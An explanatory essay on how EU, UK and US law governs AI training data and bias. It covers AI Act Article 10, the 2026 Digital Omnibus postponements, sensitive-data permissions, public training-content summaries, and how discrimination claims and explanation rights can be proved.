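The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text. Among other things, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must:

1. state its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent;
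2. assess whether it has enough suitable data;
3. examine the data for possible "biases" likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination;
4. take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them;
5. identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must suit the place and people the system is for.

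The first duty is the most relevant to finding a root cause. A company that had to write down "we assume that cost measures illness" might have noticed the problem with the hospital software, which counting patients would not have revealed. The third duty mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when patrols generate the crime records that direct later patrols. But Article 10 does not require anyone to retrain a model or to show that a skew caused a gap, and it gives no figure for "sufficiently representative". Albiero and colleagues' face recognition models were usually less accurate for women even when the training data was balanced, so a model trained on a representative dataset could still be unfair.

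*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties but left them almost unchanged. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software for sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a lending model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 10.

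Regulators will have better access than any outside researcher. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give regulators full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems where the regulators' work requires it. Regulators can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Starting with the data makes sense for machine learning, where the code may reveal little about what a model learned. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, the power dates from 2 August 2026. However, the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so for now regulators have few systems to use it on.

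The Omnibus made two other changes to access. Equality bodies and similar authorities now go through the market regulator to request documentation required by the Act, and the regulator must get it from the company if necessary. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the system and can order the company to keep relevant data and documents, which could be important to anyone who later needs to repeat a training run.

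### Sensitive data for finding discrimination

A bank cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity if it doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

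The use must be "strictly necessary", and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
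- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The Commission had proposed a test of plain "necessity", which Parliament and the Council raised to strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had recommended the stricter test in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

The permission already applies, about sixteen months before the first high-risk duties, so that companies can prepare. Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, so a company can choose not to record ethnicity in the data for those systems.

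The safeguards protect people from misuse, but they also make a finding harder to check. The ban on access by other parties appears to keep out independent researchers, and deleting the labels hinders later checks. Suppose a bank finds a gap between ethnic groups, corrects its data and deletes the labels. An applicant who doubts the correction a year later will have no labels to test it with, and the bank could not easily defend itself either.

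### The public summary for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The Omnibus did not change this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name their large public datasets and list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%. The summary must cover every stage of training and state whether the provider trained on user data or on the output of other models.

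The Commission hopes that this will help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data. It will help only a little, because the template does not require providers to state the exact mix of sources. For text, they tick one of three sizes (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more), so datasets of 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens would get the same tick. They must give demographic details only where these are relevant, practicable and "readily available". Nobody could use such a summary to calculate a group's share of the data or how often two things occur together. A summary for GPT-5.5 might show that OpenAI had reused its models' answers, but not that those answers mentioned goblins very often.

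For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for providers' public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss family of models, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Its answer to a question about whether the model had trained on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

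These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria, an image model, got an A for usefulness, although its summary lists only licensed data, for which the form requires very little detail. The AI Office could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026, which may explain some of the missing summaries. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

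### What a discrimination claim has to prove

Some of this secrecy matters less in discrimination cases, because claimants can often win without knowing why a model is unfair. In the EU and the UK, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies it cannot justify it as a proper means to a legitimate aim. American employment law has a similar claim, called disparate impact. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

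The cause at issue is the practice, such as using a certain model to reject applicants, and a claimant can usually show its effect from the decisions alone. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion, and candidates from ethnic minorities passed less often than White candidates. Nobody knew why, and the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference.

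The reason can still matter to the defence. The court added that an employer could defeat an individual's claim by showing that the person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. The equivalent for a bank would be to show that its model would have refused a particular woman even if trained on sound data. Retraining the model often cannot settle that question for an individual decision.

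Knowing the root cause of a gap can also help a bank justify it, for instance if the gap comes entirely from differences in income and income predicts repayment. But tracing a gap to accurate records does not justify it. The hospital's cost records were accurate, and the software still passed over sicker Black patients.

I think explanations based on training data are most useful for working out a remedy. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label and retrained the model, they found a likely cause of the unfairness and showed that a fairer model was possible with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting costs. A claimant needs this kind of evidence to argue that a better alternative exists.

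The rules on proof differ between countries. In the EU and the UK, a claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. The European Commission proposed a directive to make AI liability claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order could not repeal the employment statute, so workers can still sue, but they are less likely to get help from an agency that can demand data.

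### Explanations for people and for regulators

Some laws entitle people to an explanation even when they do not allege discrimination, but rarely to one based on training data. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. O'Shaughnessy describes the official examples of such reasons, which include length of employment and limited credit experience. A lender could not give "Our data contained too few women" as a reason, because the reason must be a factor the lender considered in that application.

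O'Shaughnessy studied five uses of explanation and transparency in policy, and concluded that the techniques researchers develop can be too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for policymakers. This criticism also applies to data explanations. For example, influence scores that change with the random seed would be a poor basis for a binding rule.

His own cases also suggest that uncertain evidence can still be useful. He describes American regulators' guidance on banks' models, which recommended using a variety of tests, because a single one is rarely sufficient, and having independent staff who could challenge a model's design. Under such guidance, a bank's reviewers could treat a suspicious count as a reason to retrain a model, without having to prove anything to a court.

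Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. It relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions but kept people's rights to be told about these decisions, challenge them and have a human review them. The ICO then put its guidance on explaining AI decisions under review because of the Act, so the guidance's description of a data explanation may change.

### Privacy against proof

Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, argue that the law cannot deliver both privacy and explanation. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so a real explanation has to refer to that data in detail. A customer who trusts a bank may accept a general explanation, but one who is suing it will demand proof. Providing that proof means examining the records of other people, who never agreed to it. Grant and Wischik doubt that litigants worried about discrimination would accept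 anonymised records, and they are sceptical of secure data rooms and private review by a judge, which courts had yet to test.

The conflict is real but not absolute. Claimants in an indirect discrimination case may need only the outcomes. The Court of Justice also offered a compromise in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an understandable account of how the system had used their data, and suggested that explaining how different personal details would have changed the result might be enough. If the company objected that the information contained trade secrets or other people's data, it had to show the information to a regulator or a court, which would decide what the customer could see.

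An independent expert could also run the tests on the bank's computers and report only the results. For example, the expert could report how many retrained models refuse a certain woman before and after a correction, without revealing anyone else's record. Tables of counts are usually safe to report too, unless a cell contains only one person.

This works less well when the dispute is about whether the labels are right. To find out whether clerks recorded women's approvals as refusals, somebody has to compare the files with the letters the bank sent out, which include the applicants' names.
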